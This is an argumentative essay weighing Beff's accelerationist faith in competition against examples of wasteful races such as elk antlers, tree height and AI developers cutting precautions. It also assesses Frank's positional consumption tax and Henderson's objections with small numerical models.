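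Nick Bostrom had already described the extreme case in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent organizations while eliminating everything people care about, perhaps even consciousness, if systems without it could do the same work with fewer resources. Beff expects the reverse, writing that "zombie" forms of intelligence are nothing to worry about because they will be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. He gives no evidence for this, and there is none in biology. Selection would preserve consciousness only if it did something useful that a process using fewer resources couldn't.

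### Two meanings of "what works is good"

Some of Beff's phrases suggest that whatever the universe favours is good by definition. No wasteful race could refute that, because the definition would count the race as a success. A tall forest that burned twice as much energy to keep its trunks alive would be better than a shorter one that made the same number of seeds. A reader's comment under the post imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return nutrients to the ecosystem. The fact that a process tends to produce something doesn't mean people have reason to want it.

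Elsewhere Beff makes the factual claim that competition directs resources to whatever is useful to civilization as a whole. Wasteful races do refute this as a general rule. Biology also gives a reason to expect exceptions. Cells in a body could compete by dividing as fast as possible, as cancer cells do, but bodies evolved defences against this because those with weak defences left fewer descendants. Companies compete within a single world civilization, so there is no similar selection among civilizations to favour those with better-behaved companies.

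### Races that stop

A defender of competition can reply that races limit themselves, as the height race among trees does, but a race can go far past the point that is best for all competitors before extra effort stops benefiting any one of them. The ten plants competing for light stopped only after wasting 90% of its value, and two teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can keep cutting precautions until the chance of disaster reaches 50%. Harm to outsiders also doesn't limit a race unless it affects the competitors themselves. Growers who poisoned coffee drinkers unnoticed would not reach a limit until the harm affected their own sales.

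According to a reply on the blog Nintil, Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, when a 95% selfish population might behave quite differently. In the two-plant contest, a small amount of goodwill achieves little. If each competitor values the other's gains at 5% of its own, each one's effort falls from 25 to 23.75 and its net gain rises from 25 to 26.25. Goodwill can achieve much more when people use it to support a rule. For example, a hockey player who votes to require helmets gives up no advantage in a match by doing so.

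### Races with useful by-products

Bates (2012), in a review of Frank's book, argues that we should weigh the harms of competing for status against the technological progress it brings. In a comment on Frank's essay, a reader gives the example of a status seeker in the 1980s who bought an expensive Mercedes to impress his neighbours. Manufacturers later copied its safety features in cheaper cars, and everyone became safer.

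Evolutionary races also have useful by-products. Tall forests provide wood and habitats, and simulated prey foraged better when they evolved with predators. But nothing in a race keeps these benefits in proportion to the losses it causes. The reply therefore shows that some races are worth having, and the value premise still has to be checked case by case.

By-products also affect whether a remedy helps, including Frank's proposal to replace income tax with a progressive tax on consumption. A family would report its income and subtract its savings and a standard deduction, perhaps £20,000 for a family of four. Such a family that earned £60,000 and saved £10,000 would pay tax on £30,000, and the rate would rise with spending.

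Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, argues that people care about rank more for some goods than for others, so the race for rank draws money towards those goods and away from the rest. He expects his proposed tax to lead the biggest spenders to build smaller mansions, which would reduce the pressure on the families just below them to keep up, and so on down the scale. He claims the tax could free two to four trillion dollars a year in the United States without anyone giving up anything they care deeply about.

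A contest between two AI developers shows when such a tax works. They compete for sales worth 100, and each unit of effort by either one also brings both a benefit of b. If a government charges one unit for every unit of effort and pays the money back to each developer as a fixed sum, the tax discourages effort without making the developers poorer. Each developer's effort falls from 25/(1 − b) to 25/(2 − b).

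| Benefit to each developer per unit of effort (b) | Each spends, no tax | Each spends, taxed | Each nets, no tax | Each nets, taxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.3 | 35.7 | 14.7 | 35.7 | 44.1 |
| 0.6 | 62.5 | 17.9 | 62.5 | 53.6 |

The same tax helps in the first two rows but does harm in the third, where a subsidy would be better. An official who could see only how much the developers were spending would be most tempted to tax them in the third row.

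### Bad steering

David Henderson reviewed Frank's book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization. He accepts helmet rules because a league is a voluntary association, and people who dislike its rules can play elsewhere. But he objects to extending the idea to a national tax. He suggests letting the wealthy vote on the tax, since well over 90% should be in favour if they really lose nothing by it.

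This resembles the test of common restraint, but it mixes support for restraint with support for how the government would spend the money. A rich voter might welcome a limit on everyone's mansions and still vote no because the money would go to other people. Another of Henderson's objections is stronger. Frank calls school quality inherently relative, and Henderson answers that, if so, governments could halve spending on schools without harming any pupil. Few people would accept that, because children would learn less even if every school kept its rank. Schooling is only partly positional, and a policy that treats it as wholly positional would do harm.

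Henderson adds that governments cause some of these races. Parents bid for houses near good schools, for example, because public schools admit children by address. He also doubts how much safety regulation has achieved, since American workplaces had been getting safer for decades before the federal safety agency existed.

Dwarf wheat gives some support to both sides. Breeders ended a height race that natural selection could not end, without needing a full theory of the plant. They could weigh the grain from whole plots, compare varieties side by side and go back to a taller one if they were wrong. But most wheat varieties came to share the same few dwarfing genes and their drawbacks, which fits Beff's warning about lost variety. Farmers who save seed from their largest plants are also steering selection, and they may make the race worse.

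His warning about ignorance applies most strongly to officials who try to choose winners. A rule-maker could halve every bull's antlers, or impose an equal waiting period on AI developers of the kind Amodei proposed, without deciding who should win. The rule-maker would still have to know that the effort is mostly positional.

Self-interest is a harder problem. Frank himself complains that companies buy favours from legislators with campaign contributions, and the same companies could buy exemptions from a tax on positional spending. Alexander considers a monarch above all competition but concedes that the monarch might be a Stalin. Real monarchs still face competition, since they need generals and officials to stay in power.

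Beff would rather have many small states with different rules competing for members and capital. That might expose bad rules faster than a single government would. But the states would then be in a race of their own, because they can attract businesses by dropping protections, which is another of Alexander's examples. A neighbour's AI could also harm the residents of a careful state.

### What a counterexample can prove

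One wasteful race, such as the height race among wheat plants, is enough to refute the claim that competition always produces good results. Evolution therefore does not support Beff's call for "faith" in the process.

A wasteful race like the elk's doesn't refute the claim that competition usually produces good results. Frank concludes from the elk that there can be "no presumption" in favour of competition, which goes further than the example allows. If 90 of every 100 contests turned out well, it would be reasonable to presume that an unfamiliar contest was one of the 90 until somebody showed that it met the conditions for waste. Finding more examples like the elk wouldn't settle how common wasteful contests are. That would require testing a sample of contests that weren't chosen for their outcomes, which neither Frank nor Alexander did.

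Elk antlers do not show that any other race is bad. Elk, armies and mobile phone makers all try to outdo their rivals, but competition among phone makers gives customers better phones. Each race needs its own evidence that it meets the conditions for waste, and judging it bad overall also requires counting its effects on outsiders.

Even a race that is bad overall may have no remedy that improves on it. Suppose a race wastes 30 units of value a year. A rule that ends half the waste saves 15, and it is worth having if enforcing it uses up five. But if the rule also protects the largest firms from competition and customers lose 12 as a result, people are two units worse off overall than they were under the race. A real race therefore has to be compared with a real rule, not an ideal one. Beff's third premise makes the opposite mistake when it compares the worst kind of central control with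 competition at its best.

Defenders of the accelerationist case can accept a counterexample if they claim only that AI developers will do better left alone than under the rules governments are likely to make. Neither Fisher's theorem nor the elk example shows whether this is true. Better evidence would come from contests that some places restrict and others don't, such as hockey leagues with different helmet rules. Such comparisons work because a league that chooses badly can copy another the next season. They are much less useful for judging a mistake that would harm every competitor at once, because no unharmed league would remain to copy.
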